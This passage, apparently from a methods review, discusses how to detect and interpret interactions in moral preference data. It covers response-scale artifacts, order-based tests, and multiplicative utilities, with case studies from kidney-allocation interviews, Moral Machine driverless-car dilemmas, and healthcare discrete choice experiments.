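How consistently people choose may be more informative. In a Bradley–Terry model with weights of 4 for life-years and 2 and 1 for two other features, a patient who is better on all three has a 99.9% chance of being chosen. A patient who is better on life-years but worse on the other two leads by only one point and has a 73% chance. Someone who looked only at life-years, and slipped in one choice out of ten, would pick the patient with more life-years 90% of the time in both cases.

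In the interviews, participants seemed to decide quickly when every important feature favoured the same patient and to struggle when the features conflicted. This hints that they considered more than the top feature, since someone who looked only at that feature would not have noticed the conflict. In the third comparison, Participant 5 noticed the conflict, called the choice "really difficult" and only then decided by life-years. In that case, at least, the rule settled a choice that weighing had left open.

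## Can the response scale or a missing feature explain the interaction away?

Suppose a survey finds that dependents count for more when a patient is young. Respondents may still have added up fixed weights for each feature. A curved response scale may have distorted their scores, or they may have been weighing something the survey never stated, such as the children's ages. A curved scale can explain some interactions, but of the two, only an unstated feature can explain a reversal like the one in the worked example.

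### Interactions that come from the response scale

The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%, so an extra point changes the probability of choosing a patient most when the two patients are evenly matched.

Suppose youth and dependents each add exactly 1 point, whatever the value of the other. Against a strong rival, the four kinds of patient might have leads of −2, −1, −1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.12, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.50. The interaction contrast is 0.50 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.08. Dependents raise an old patient's chance by 15 percentage points and a young patient's by 23, although they add one point to each score. With weaker rivals, the interaction disappears and then changes direction:

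| Rival | Old, no dependents | Old, dependents | Young, no dependents | Young, dependents | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

This affects any conjoint study that measures interactions as differences between choice probabilities. The measured interaction can depend on how strong the rival profiles are.

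Ratings have the same problem, because a scale from 0 to 100 also has two ends. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, discusses an example from research on how people judge whether one event predicts another, such as a medicine and recovery. People tend to overrate the connection when either the medicine or recovery is common. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2013) reported that the two biases together were larger than the sum of their separate effects. Additive impressions could produce an interaction of 8 points on a 100-point scale, so this finding does not necessarily contradict Shavit's model, which adds the two effects.

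Shavit works out when this explanation could apply. When both features push the rating in the same direction, the curve makes their combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects if all four average ratings are below the midpoint, and smaller if all four are above it. If the averages fall on both sides, the result depends on the exact numbers. In the 2013 study, the averages fell on both sides of the midpoint in one experiment and at or above it in the other. Shavit concludes that the curve does not explain the interaction, and proposes fitting an additive model and a model with an interaction to the same new data.

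Researchers who know the shape of the curve can reverse it. Taking log odds turns 0.12, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.50 back into −2, −1, −1 and 0, and the contrast is zero. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model is therefore safer than comparing raw percentages, but only if the model assumes the right curve. If people answer at random in one choice out of ten, leads of 0, 2, 2 and 4 give probabilities of 0.50, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.93. Their log odds are 0, 1.68, 1.68 and 2.65, so fitting the model would give an interaction of about −0.7 when there is none.

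### Which interactions survive a change of scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, asked what researchers can conclude if they know only that the curve rises. In a hypothetical memory experiment, people try to recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, and recall falls further in one condition than in another. The chance of recall is only an indicator of how much information people have stored, so the larger drop does not establish that they forget faster in that condition. Loftus draws four rising curves that could connect stored information to the chance of recall. With two of them, people do lose information faster in that condition. With the third, they lose it equally fast in both, and with the fourth they lose it more slowly.

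*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

An interaction is removable if rescaling the results with some rising curve makes them additive. A rising curve can stretch or squeeze the gaps between results, but it cannot change their order. So if having dependents helps young patients and hurts old ones, it does so on every such scale. Under an additive rule, having dependents would affect both groups in the same direction, so no rescaling can remove this crossing interaction. Loftus points out that knowing the curve is S-shaped does not help with patterns that don't cross, because an S-shaped curve bends upwards in one part and downwards in another.

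A third pattern falls between these two, in which a feature has an effect at one level of another feature and exactly none at the other level. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this borderline nonremovable. The scores for age and dependents in the worked example fit this pattern. Dependents make no difference to an old patient's score, and equal scores stay equal after any rescaling. But it is hard to establish that an effect is exactly zero. If dependents added 0.1 points for an old patient, the four scores would be 0, 0.1, 2 and 3. Relabeling these as 0, 1, 2 and 3 would keep their order and make them additive, with 2 points for youth and 1 for dependents.

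In a two-by-two table, a feature's effect in each row is its main effect plus or minus half the interaction contrast. For dependents this is 0.5 ± 0.5, or 1 point for the young and 0 for the old. The effect can change direction between rows only if half the contrast is larger than the main effect. *Buy three but get only two* (2014) concludes that the smallest of the three effects in such a table is always uninterpretable. An interaction smaller than both main effects could therefore come from the scale.

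Removable interactions are common. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and classified only four as nonremovable. They also showed 100 psychology students and staff a graph of a removable interaction, and only four recognised the problem.

Some of the psychological evidence for shifting weights has the same weakness. Birnbaum's lines for pairs of bad deeds spread apart without crossing, so whether they support an interaction depends on the checks for a curved response scale. The footbridge experiment by Greene and colleagues is a borderline case, because three of the four actions had similar ratings. The war study is less vulnerable to this problem, because participants chose between options instead of rating them.

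### Tests that use only order

A third feature can turn a borderline or removable interaction into a crossing one. In the worked example, the third feature is waiting time:

| | Dependents, shorter wait | No dependents, longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 3 | 2.75 |
| Old | 0 | 0.75 |

The higher score is on the left for young patients and on the right for old ones. This remains true if dependents add 0.1 points for an old patient, since 0.1 is less than 0.75. In that case, a rescaling could remove the interaction between age and dependents when we look at those two features alone, but it could not remove the reversal.

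The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed the theory behind such tests, called conjoint measurement, in 1964. It gives conditions under which the order of combinations shows that two features contribute additively. One condition, independence, requires the order of one feature's values to stay the same at every value of the other. The table violates independence if we treat each combination of dependents and waiting time as one value. The reversal is therefore evidence of an interaction between the features as described, whatever the response scale.

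Independence is not enough when there are only two features with three or more values each. Loftus explains a further condition, double cancellation, with hypothetical results like these:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from bottom to top, so independence holds. Suppose an additive rule produced these results, perhaps with its totals passed through a rising curve. Since rb (0.70) exceeds qc (0.65), r + b must be greater than q + c. Since qa (0.45) exceeds pb (0.35), q + a must be greater than p + b. Adding these inequalities and cancelling q and b gives r + a greater than p + c. But ra is 0.50 and pc is 0.55, so no additive rule fits. If pc were 0.40, the results would pass the test.

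With three or more features, preferential independence tests whether an additive score can represent the choices. It is necessary, and Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that it is also sufficient, given some technical conditions. The worked example fails this test, so no additive score can produce the reversal. The closeness rule from the kidney interviews cannot produce it either if the rule ignores age, because the differences in dependents and waiting are the same in both pairs.

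Real answers contain errors, so a researcher still needs to show that the reversal is not due to chance. The worked example implies that 56% of answers favour the patient with dependents when both patients are young and 32% when both are old. To have an 80% chance of showing that the first figure is above 50%, the researcher would need about 500 answers to that question, but only about 60 answers to the other would be needed to show that the second is below 50%. If the extra wait were shorter, worth 0.5 points instead of 0.75, the figures would be 62% and 38%, and about 130 answers to each question would be enough.

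Statistical software can also hide a crossing if its rescaling is allowed to merge neighbouring values. In an example from Birnbaum (1982), one row of results is 5 and 8 and another is 6 and 7. The second row is higher on the left and lower on the right, which no additive rule allows. But rescaling can turn 5 and 6 into 6, and 7 and 8 into 8, so the two rows become identical and appear perfectly additive. Dunn and Anderson (2024), in *The monotonic linear model*, revisit how to test whether rescaling can remove an interaction.

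### Multiplying instead of adding

Decision analysts have another way to relax additivity. Ralph Keeney, who wrote a standard textbook on decisions with several objectives with Howard Raiffa, worked with utility functions. These are scores built so that a person choosing between gambles prefers the one with the highest average score. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives two conditions for three or more features. First, trade-offs between one chosen feature and each of the others must not depend on the remaining features. Second, preferences between gambles on the chosen feature must not depend on where the others are fixed. The utility function is then either additive or multiplicative, and the multiplicative form is:

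1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

Here u is the utility of the whole profile, and each uᵢ runs from 0 for a feature's worst value to 1 for its best. The constant kᵢ is the utility of a profile that is best on feature i and worst on everything else. The constant k makes the best profile's utility equal to 1. If the kᵢ add up to 1, the additive form applies instead. With two features, multiplying out gives:

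u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + kk₁k₂u₁u₂

The last term is an interaction. In the version of the example where dependents add 0.1 points for an old patient, dividing the scores by 3 makes them run from 0 to 1. Youth then has a constant of 0.667, dependents have a constant of 0.033, and k is 13.5. The value of 1 + ku is 1 for an old patient without dependents, 1.45 for an old patient with them, 10 for a young patient without them, and 14.5 for a young patient with them. Having dependents therefore multiplies 1 + ku by 1.45 at either age.

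Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative formula into an additive one, so its interaction is removable and it cannot produce the reversal. If two patients are the same age, the age factor cancels, and the comparison between dependents and waiting is the same whether both patients are young or both are old.

The interaction still matters for gambles, where the size of each gap between scores counts. In the original worked example, a 50/50 gamble between helping a young patient with dependents and an old one without them has an average score of 1.5. A 50/50 gamble between helping a young patient without dependents and an old one with them averages 1. Under an additive rule, the two averages would be equal. If people judge gambles by average utility, a preference between these two would be evidence of an interaction without any rating scale.

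A multilinear formula is more flexible because each product of features can have its own constant. The score in the worked example has this form. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem used such a formula to model how 20 US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings from cloud height, visibility and remaining fuel. Each pilot then chose the safer landing in 40 pairs, and the researchers found the formula's predictions satisfactory. But the formula had eight constants for three features.

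Even when an additive score exists, asking about features separately may not reveal it. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a factor for consumption. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum that ranks lives the same way. Asked which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally answer 0.6, but the halfway point on the additive scale is 0.45. An analyst who used 0.6 as the midpoint and added up the features could rank lives wrongly, even though the person's preferences satisfy every condition for an additive score.

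### When age stands in for something else

No response curve can explain the reversal, but the survey may have left out a feature that people cared about. The kidney interviewees used the patient's age as a stand-in for the children's ages. Suppose someone gives 1 point for having children under 18 and nothing for adult children, whatever the patient's age. Let c equal 1 if there are children under 18 and 0 otherwise. The score is then additive:

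S = 2y + c + 0.75t

If the survey says only that a patient has dependents, the respondent has to guess whether they are children under 18. Someone might assume a 90% chance of this for a young patient but only a 10% chance for an old one. Having dependents is then worth 0.9 points on average for the young patient and 0.1 for the old one. Since a longer wait is worth 0.75, the choice reverses, as in the worked example. The order-based tests correctly reject an additive rule for age, dependents and waiting time, but they cannot show whether an additive rule would work for a different list of features.

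Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives*, advises analysts to find out why the value of one feature depends on another, and then to split or transform the features to reduce this dependence. In the kidney case, "dependents" could become "children under 18", "adult children" and "elderly parents". This would also help to reveal goals missing from the original list. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) warn that people who overlook a key objective may ignore information that would distinguish their options.

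Schwarz extends this approach to values in general. He likes cycling and listening to music, but he dislikes doing both at once. He explains this by saying that he also cares about being able to focus on each activity. If he cared only about cycling and music, he argues, he would have to want both. Whenever values seem not to add, he expects to find something else that matters.

Schwarz gives a similar answer to the view that happiness is good for the virtuous and bad for the vicious. People who hold this view probably also care whether someone gets what they deserve. We can check this with the values from Brown's version of the example:

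| Person | Value | Points for virtue | Points for getting what they deserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns add up to the value in every row, so there is no longer an interaction. Happiness no longer adds points of its own, and matters only because virtuous people deserve it and vicious people do not.

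Schwarz's main requirement is separability, which means that replacing one component with another always changes the total in the same direction. On his view, if a replacement sometimes makes things better and sometimes worse, we have not yet found all the relevant components. He treats additivity as a guide for describing values, not as a claim that observations could refute.

A reader of Schwarz's essay pointed out that the step from separability to an additive score assumes we can match intermediate values by adjusting a component. This assumption could fail if the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people, because the possible values would then form two groups with a gap between them. Schwarz agreed that it might fail but was unsure whether this was a serious problem.

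### When a new feature explains nothing

Schwarz accepts that additivity in his sense is compatible with any values. If nothing else works, we can treat each complete combination as a single feature with its own value. In the worked example, the eight combinations of age, dependents and waiting time become eight features, and exactly one applies to each patient. Each score is still technically a sum, but this method can fit any set of scores and cannot predict the score of a combination we have not already scored. With six features and five values each, we would have to estimate 15,625 numbers.

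The table about happiness shows a milder version of the problem. Whether someone gets what they deserve depends entirely on whether they are virtuous and whether they are happy. A model with a starting value and separate points for virtue, happiness and desert has four numbers to fit four cases, so it can fit any result. Desert is more than a new label for the interaction only because people also apply it elsewhere, for example to wages and punishments.

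A new feature should therefore have support apart from the interaction it removes, and it should predict choices in cases that weren't used to select it. The children's ages meet the first requirement because they came from the interviewees, not from an attempt to save an additive model. They also lead to testable predictions. If people care about children who still need care, a child of 10 should count for as much when the patient is 62 as when the patient is 42. If they care more generally about anyone who needs care, an elderly parent who relies on the patient should count too, even if the patient is old.

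Some new features only move the interaction into their own calculation. Participant 14 in the kidney interviews said that 10 extra years could be the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult. We might capture this with a feature that counts the years of childhood the child would spend with a living parent. Ten extra years would add 10 such years for a child of 8 but only 2 for a child of 16. The score could add this feature to the others, but calculating it requires both the patient's life-years and the child's age, so the value of extra years still depends on how old the child is.

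### An experiment that states the children's ages

A survey could separate the two explanations by varying the patient's age and the children's ages independently. The kidney interviews could not do this, because their profiles gave the number of dependents but neither age. The patients might be 42 or 62, with no children, a child of 10 or a child of 20. All of these combinations are possible, although a 62-year-old with a child of 10 is less common. The points that a child adds would be:

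| Patient and child | If only the child's age matters | If only the patient's age matters |
|---|---|---|
| Patient of 42, child of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient of 42, child of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient of 62, child of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient of 62, child of 20 | 0 | 0 |

When a survey mentions only dependents, people probably imagine the cases in the first and last rows, where the explanations make the same predictions. Their predictions differ in the middle rows. Each patient with a child should be compared with a patient of the same age who has no children but has waited longer. If the longer wait is worth 0.75 points, someone who cares only about the child's age will choose the 62-year-old with a child of 10, while someone who cares only about the patient's age will choose the childless patient. A curved response scale cannot account for this difference because the predictions are about which patient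 is chosen.

Every profile should also state the same expected gain in life-years, because respondents could otherwise infer that from the patient's age too. The same people should answer at both patient ages, so that disagreements between respondents are not mistaken for an interaction. A second group, chosen at random, could see the same patients described only as having dependents. If the children's ages explain the reversal, it should appear in this group and disappear in the group that sees the ages. Asking the second group afterwards how old they had imagined the children to be would check this explanation directly.

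The survey needs enough combinations to estimate the interaction separately. Shavit gives an example with three two-valued features, in which the true main effect is 1.0 and the analysis leaves out an interaction of 0.7. If researchers save effort by using only four of the eight combinations, they estimate a main effect of 1.7, because those combinations don't allow the two effects to be separated. Using all eight gives the correct 1.0.

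A missing feature could also explain only part of the interaction. If a child of 10 added 1 point for a patient of 42 and 0.6 for a patient of 62, the child's age would explain part of the original difference, but a wait worth 0.75 points would still reverse the choice. The remaining interaction would need another explanation, such as configural weighting.

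## Interactions found in driverless-car dilemmas

The Moral Machine website collected enough answers for researchers to look for interactions that nobody had thought to test. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a driverless car will kill one of two groups, each with one to five characters. The 20 types of character include girls, old men, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. Visitors answer 13 dilemmas per session. One is completely random, and the other 12 focus on six contrasts: sex, age, fitness, social status, humans or pets, and the number of lives. The website also varies which group the car is heading towards, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

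Awad and colleagues reported average effects, not interactions. For example, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) searched for interactions in 15,226,477 of the decisions, all from dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

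### Finding what a simple model misses

Testing every possible interaction was impractical. Describing one of these dilemmas takes 42 numbers: 20 character counts for each group, the car's direction and the crossing signal. Those numbers allow 11,480 three-way interactions, and an interaction could involve many more than three of them. Significance tests would not have shortened the list much, because with millions of answers even a tiny effect is statistically significant.

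Agrawal and colleagues compared two models. The first is a Bradley–Terry model with 22 weights and no interactions. Each type of character has a fixed weight, and a group's score is the sum of its members' weights. A group loses points if the car has to swerve to save it, and also if its members are crossing illegally. The researchers call this the hybrid model because it combines the value of the lives saved with moral rules.

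They then trained a neural network, a flexible model that can learn interactions without anyone specifying them. The network predicted people's choices less accurately than the hybrid model when both had little data, but overtook it as the data grew. This suggested that the choices contained regular patterns the hybrid model could not represent.

The researchers looked for the patterns in the dilemmas where the two models disagreed most. They worked out what these dilemmas had in common, added it to the simple model as a feature, refitted the model and repeated the process.

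A more common approach is to look at the dilemmas where a model's predictions are furthest from the data, but in a large dataset, the data for these dilemmas may be the least reliable. The hybrid model's largest error was for a dilemma in which a car was heading towards four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 answers let the people die. The hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11% and 26%, so the models were probably right.

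Agrawal and colleagues describe the 99.4% as noise, but it is too extreme to be ordinary sampling error. If the true figure were 17%, 649 independent answers would give a result between 14% and 20% about 95% of the time. A program or a single visitor may have sent the same answer repeatedly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which uses the same public data, screens out bots.

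The argument for using the network can be stated exactly. Let f be the true share of people who would choose a given side, y the share in the data, g the simple model's prediction and n the network's prediction. If the noise in y is random with variance σ², the average squared errors are:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

E[(n − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[2(f − g)(n − f) + (n − f)²]

Both lines contain the simple model's true error, which the researcher wants to find. The data add noise to this error, and the network adds terms that depend on its own errors. The network gives a better estimate of the simple model's error when those terms add up to less than σ². Researchers can't check this condition directly because f is unknown, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed it held once the network predicted better than the simple model.

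The largest disagreements between the models involved a person crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally on the other side. In one such dilemma, the hybrid model predicted that 70% of people would let the person die. The network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30% of 2,541 answers. The hybrid model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers therefore added a feature that favours humans whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals.

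### How little accuracy the interactions added

The researchers fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. Accuracy is the share of individual decisions that a model predicts correctly. The last column is based on pairs of decisions, one to save the left group and one to save the right. It shows how often the model predicted a higher chance of saving the left group for the first decision than for the second.

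| Model | Accuracy | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only (swerving and illegal crossing) | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Character weights only | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Hybrid with six group contrasts | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| With further group contrasts | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| With two-way conjunctions | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| With three-way conjunctions | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |
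| Empirical ceiling | 0.804 | 0.890 |

A group contrast applies when the two groups differ in a particular way, such as one being old and the other young. Because it depends on both groups, it is not strictly an interaction between features of one group. The website's designers had built the first six contrasts into the dilemmas. Later contrasts included doctors against other people. A two-way conjunction combines a contrast with the crossing signal or the car's direction, and a three-way conjunction combines all three.

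Adding the conjunctions raised accuracy from 0.764 to 0.768, or four more correct predictions per thousand. All the additions to the hybrid model together gained only 12 per thousand. The ceiling is the accuracy of predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma, scored on the same answers that determined the majority. It overestimates the achievable accuracy, because a dilemma with only one answer is always predicted correctly. The network may therefore be closer to the true limit than the table suggests.

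Accuracy is also a crude measure of an interaction's importance. It changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, so correcting a forecast from 76% to 64% has no effect on it. This may be why the two-way conjunctions improved the ranking but not the accuracy. Even large corrections have little effect on overall accuracy if they apply to few dilemmas. In the dilemma with the illegally crossing person and the animal, replacing the hybrid model's prediction with the network's would raise accuracy from 30% to 70%, but that dilemma accounts for only 2,541 of the 15 million answers.

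An automatic search for interactions produced a less accurate model than the researchers did by reading the disagreements. The search started with two- and three-way interactions among the hybrid model's own features and repeatedly removed those whose weights could plausibly be zero. With the 181 features that remained, accuracy was 0.758, lower than the hybrid model reached with six contrasts. One reason is that "humans against animals" depends on all the characters present. It is at least a twenty-way interaction of character counts, but a researcher who thinks of it can add it as a single feature.

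Many of the more than 200 weights in Agrawal and colleagues' final model make sense only in combination, although the researchers call the model entirely interpretable because every feature has a name. A dog and a man have nearly equal weights (0.333 and 0.339), for instance, because a separate feature, with a weight of 1.034, favours humans over animals.

### Criminals against dogs

Patterns found by searching a dataset can be accidents of that dataset, so the researchers tested three of the patterns they had found in new experiments, registering their predictions in advance. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and planned to keep 1,956 after attention checks. Each participant judged 28 dilemmas, 14 of which tested the predictions.

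In one experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. The researchers also varied the car's direction and the crossing signal. Participants saved the criminal 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the version, and the other men 79% to 91% of the time. All 18 comparisons between the criminal and another man were statistically significant. Visitors to the original website had saved the criminal less often, 37% to 56% of the time.

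Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people deny criminals the protection they normally give to humans over animals. The evidence is mainly that their model, which already had a low weight for criminals, still made errors when it gave criminals the usual advantage over animals.

The experiment is weaker evidence, because a low fixed weight for criminals would also make people save them less often. A better test would also compare criminals with other men. If a man scores 2 points above a dog and 0.5 above a criminal, then with fixed weights the criminal should score 1.5 points above the dog and be saved 82% of the time. A lower figure would show that being a criminal counts for more when the rival is an animal, though this would still be an effect of the rival rather than an interaction.

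### Children who cross illegally

Another experiment tested whether people excuse children for breaking the law. Participants chose between saving a child and saving an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each group. In an additive model the added adults cancel out, so the share of people who save the child's group should be the same in both cases.

On the website, it barely changed when the child's group was crossing legally, but fell by 11 to 13 percentage points when the group was crossing illegally. The researchers suggest that a child may not know better, but an adult in the group should.

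The next table shows how much the share fell when the adults were added. The paper's table for the experiment labels the two kinds of group the opposite way from its text and the website data. Those labels are reversed here, on the assumption that they were swapped by mistake. Asterisks mark statistically significant results in the experiment.

| Child and direction of the car | Website, legal | Website, illegal | Experiment, legal | Experiment, illegal |
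|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy, car heading towards him | 0 | 12 | 6* | 7* |
| Girl, car heading towards her | 2 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Boy, car heading towards the old man | 0 | 12 | −1 | 6* |
| Girl, car heading towards the old woman | 1 | 11 | 1 | 8* |

The researchers predicted a difference in the four cases of illegal crossing, but not in the four legal cases or the four with no signal. One predicted effect, for a girl crossing illegally in the car's path, was not significant, and one unpredicted effect appeared, for a boy crossing legally in the car's path. Neither result is very surprising. The effects were about half as large as on the website, so the experiment needed a larger sample. Eight independent tests at the 5% level also have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive.

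The more serious problem is that counting significant results does not test the interaction, which is whether adding the adults matters more when the child's group is crossing illegally. Legality changed the effect of adding the adults by only about 1 point when the car was heading towards the child, and by about 7 points when it was heading towards the old person. The website data show a clear interaction in all four rows, so the experiment only partly confirms it.

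The website's results count against a simpler explanation, that each lawbreaker might reduce a group's claim to be saved. On this account, adding an adult to the child's group weakens its claim because two people are breaking the law instead of one. The share who save the child should then rise when the child's group crosses legally, because the old person's group is crossing illegally, but it did not.

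This pattern is the best evidence of the three for an interaction, because neither fixed weights nor a curved response scale could produce it.

### When there is no crossing signal

In the last experiment, people chose between saving men or women, and between saving large people or athletes. On average, people favour the women and the athletes, whom the researchers call higher-valued. If people are unsure who has right of way because the signal is missing, they should save someone in the car's path at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing.

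When there was no crossing signal, the rate at which participants saved women and athletes in the car's path did not differ from the halfway point between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. For four other pedestrians, the rate was below halfway. Participants saved a man only 14% of the time, compared with a halfway point of 25%. The rate was 19% for an old man (halfway point 27%), 15% for a large man (27%) and 16% for a large woman (26%). All eight predictions held, four of a difference and four of no difference. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people give higher-valued pedestrians the benefit of the doubt but assume that the others are probably crossing illegally.

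However, fixed weights and a curved response scale could produce the same results. Suppose a man in the car's path trails the woman by 1.8 points when there is no signal, and so has a 14% chance of being saved. If the signal adds or subtracts 1.7 points, his chance becomes 48% or 3%, which average 25% rather than 14%. A woman in the car's path starts near 50%, where the curve is symmetrical, so her average stays close to her starting chance.

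Two facts count against this explanation. First, the researchers report that people treated the man almost as if he were crossing illegally, but fixed weights would put his chance when crossing illegally at 3%, well below 14%. Second, the website's figures for a man were 19% with no signal and 39% at the halfway point, and fixed weights would produce these only if his chances with a signal were about 2% and 76%. The 2% figure is unlikely, because at least 11% of the website's answers favoured pets over an equal number of people in the 44 dilemmas described earlier. An interaction probably exists, but the curve may explain part of the gap.

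### From pooled answers to one person

These results describe groups of people. Each participant in the experiments saw only four or six of the 24 dilemmas that tested a given prediction, and the researchers compared overall shares for each dilemma. A 12-point fall could mean that everyone became slightly less likely to save the child's group, or that 12% of people changed their answer while the rest ignored the added adults.

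Pooling can also create an interaction that no individual has, even if everyone sees the same kinds of dilemma. Imagine that half of the website's visitors give youth 4 points and ignore the law, while the other half give crossing legally 4 points and ignore age. A group with one of these advantages would have a 74% chance of being saved over an otherwise equal group, and a group with both would have a 98% chance. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone would need about 1 point for each advantage and another 1.9 for the combination, which is a large interaction even though no visitor's weight on one feature depends on the other. Pooling could affect the conjunctions in Agrawal and colleagues' model, but not the test with the added adults.

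Pooled models can still predict individuals fairly well. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) compared neural networks each trained on 30 answers from one participant with a network trained on everyone's answers. The individual networks averaged 79% accuracy and the shared one 77%, with overlapping margins of error. Finding one person's interactions requires a model fitted to many more of that person's answers.

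The forced choices may also misrepresent what people want. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked American and British participants how driverless cars should be programmed. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when others could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. The Moral Machine researchers replied that the equal option did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray had already tested a version that did, and 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

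"The Moral Machine experiment" also reported how 585,531 visitors set sliders for the importance of each feature. Most favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally, but the most common setting for gender and fitness was to treat people equally. The missing-signal interaction therefore involves two features that many people would rather ignore, while the interaction about children involves age and legality, which more people think should count. Neither the sliders nor Bigman and Gray's questions could reveal interactions, because each covered only one feature at a time.

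The dilemmas also leave out uncertainty. Participants know exactly who is in the road and who will die, while doctors choosing between kidney patients can only estimate what each would gain.

### Later work with the data and the method

More flexible models have not predicted the choices much better. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) reports 77% accuracy on Moral Machine data for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. This is almost the same as Agrawal and colleagues' result, although the two studies may have used different sets of dilemmas.

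Other recent studies have returned to average effects or fixed weights. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely language models match people by comparing nine average effects. A language model could match all nine and still treat a child crossing illegally quite differently than people do. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one set of additive Bradley–Terry weights to each of 137 countries.

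The disagreement method originally required a huge dataset to train the network, but *Centaur* (2024) replaces the network with a general model of human behaviour that needs no new training. In a study where fewer than 100 participants chose between options that experts had rated, the method showed that people sometimes chose the option with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it, a pattern that a simpler model had missed. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), Binz, Rmus and colleagues automated the step of revising the simple model. A survey of a few dozen people about kidney patients could use the same approach, provided the general model predicts moral choices well enough to serve as a guide.

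## Interactions found in choices between patients

Agrawal and colleagues could search millions of answers for interactions nobody had predicted. Studies of medical priorities usually have a few hundred participants, so researchers have to choose in advance which interactions to look for, and many don't look for any.

Health economists often use discrete choice experiments, which work much like conjoint analysis. Participants repeatedly choose between profiles, such as two patients or two treatment programmes, and researchers estimate from these choices how much each feature matters.

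### Experiments with little room for interactions

For *Societal preferences for distributive justice in the allocation of healthcare resources*, Skedgel, Wailoo and Akehurst collected 656 questionnaires in Canada, mostly from the general public. Participants chose which of two cancer programmes to fund. The programmes differed in the patients' age, their life expectancy without treatment, their health before and after treatment, the life years they would gain and the number of people treated.

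Each of the six features had three possible values. The researchers built 18 pairs of programmes to estimate the effect of each feature and one interaction, between life years gained and health after treatment. The 18 pairs produce only 18 choice proportions, too few to estimate six weights and all 15 two-way interactions together.

The one interaction in the design is already part of the usual measure of health gain, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Economists calculate QALYs by multiplying years of life by a quality score, where 1 means full health. Ten years at a score of 0.9 equal 9 QALYs, while ten years at 0.5 equal 5, so an extra year counts for more when the patient is healthier.

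Only 3% of the public chose the programme with more total QALYs every time. On average, participants favoured younger patients and programmes that helped more people, and they avoided programmes that left patients in poor health. These are all effects of single features. Small interactions would have been hard to detect, because 27% of participants changed their answer when one question was repeated with the two programmes swapped.

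Skedgel and colleagues also left out patients' responsibility for their illness, so their experiment cannot show whether responsibility counts for more in some patients than in others. They found public support for considering responsibility but little ethical justification.

Lancsar, Wildman and colleagues (2011), in *Deriving distributional weights for QALYs through discrete choice experiments*, asked whether a QALY should count for more when it goes to certain patients. The profiles differed in age at disease onset, expected age at death, severity of the condition and QALYs gained. They concluded that QALYs generally need no extra weight, and that the few exceptions are relatively small.

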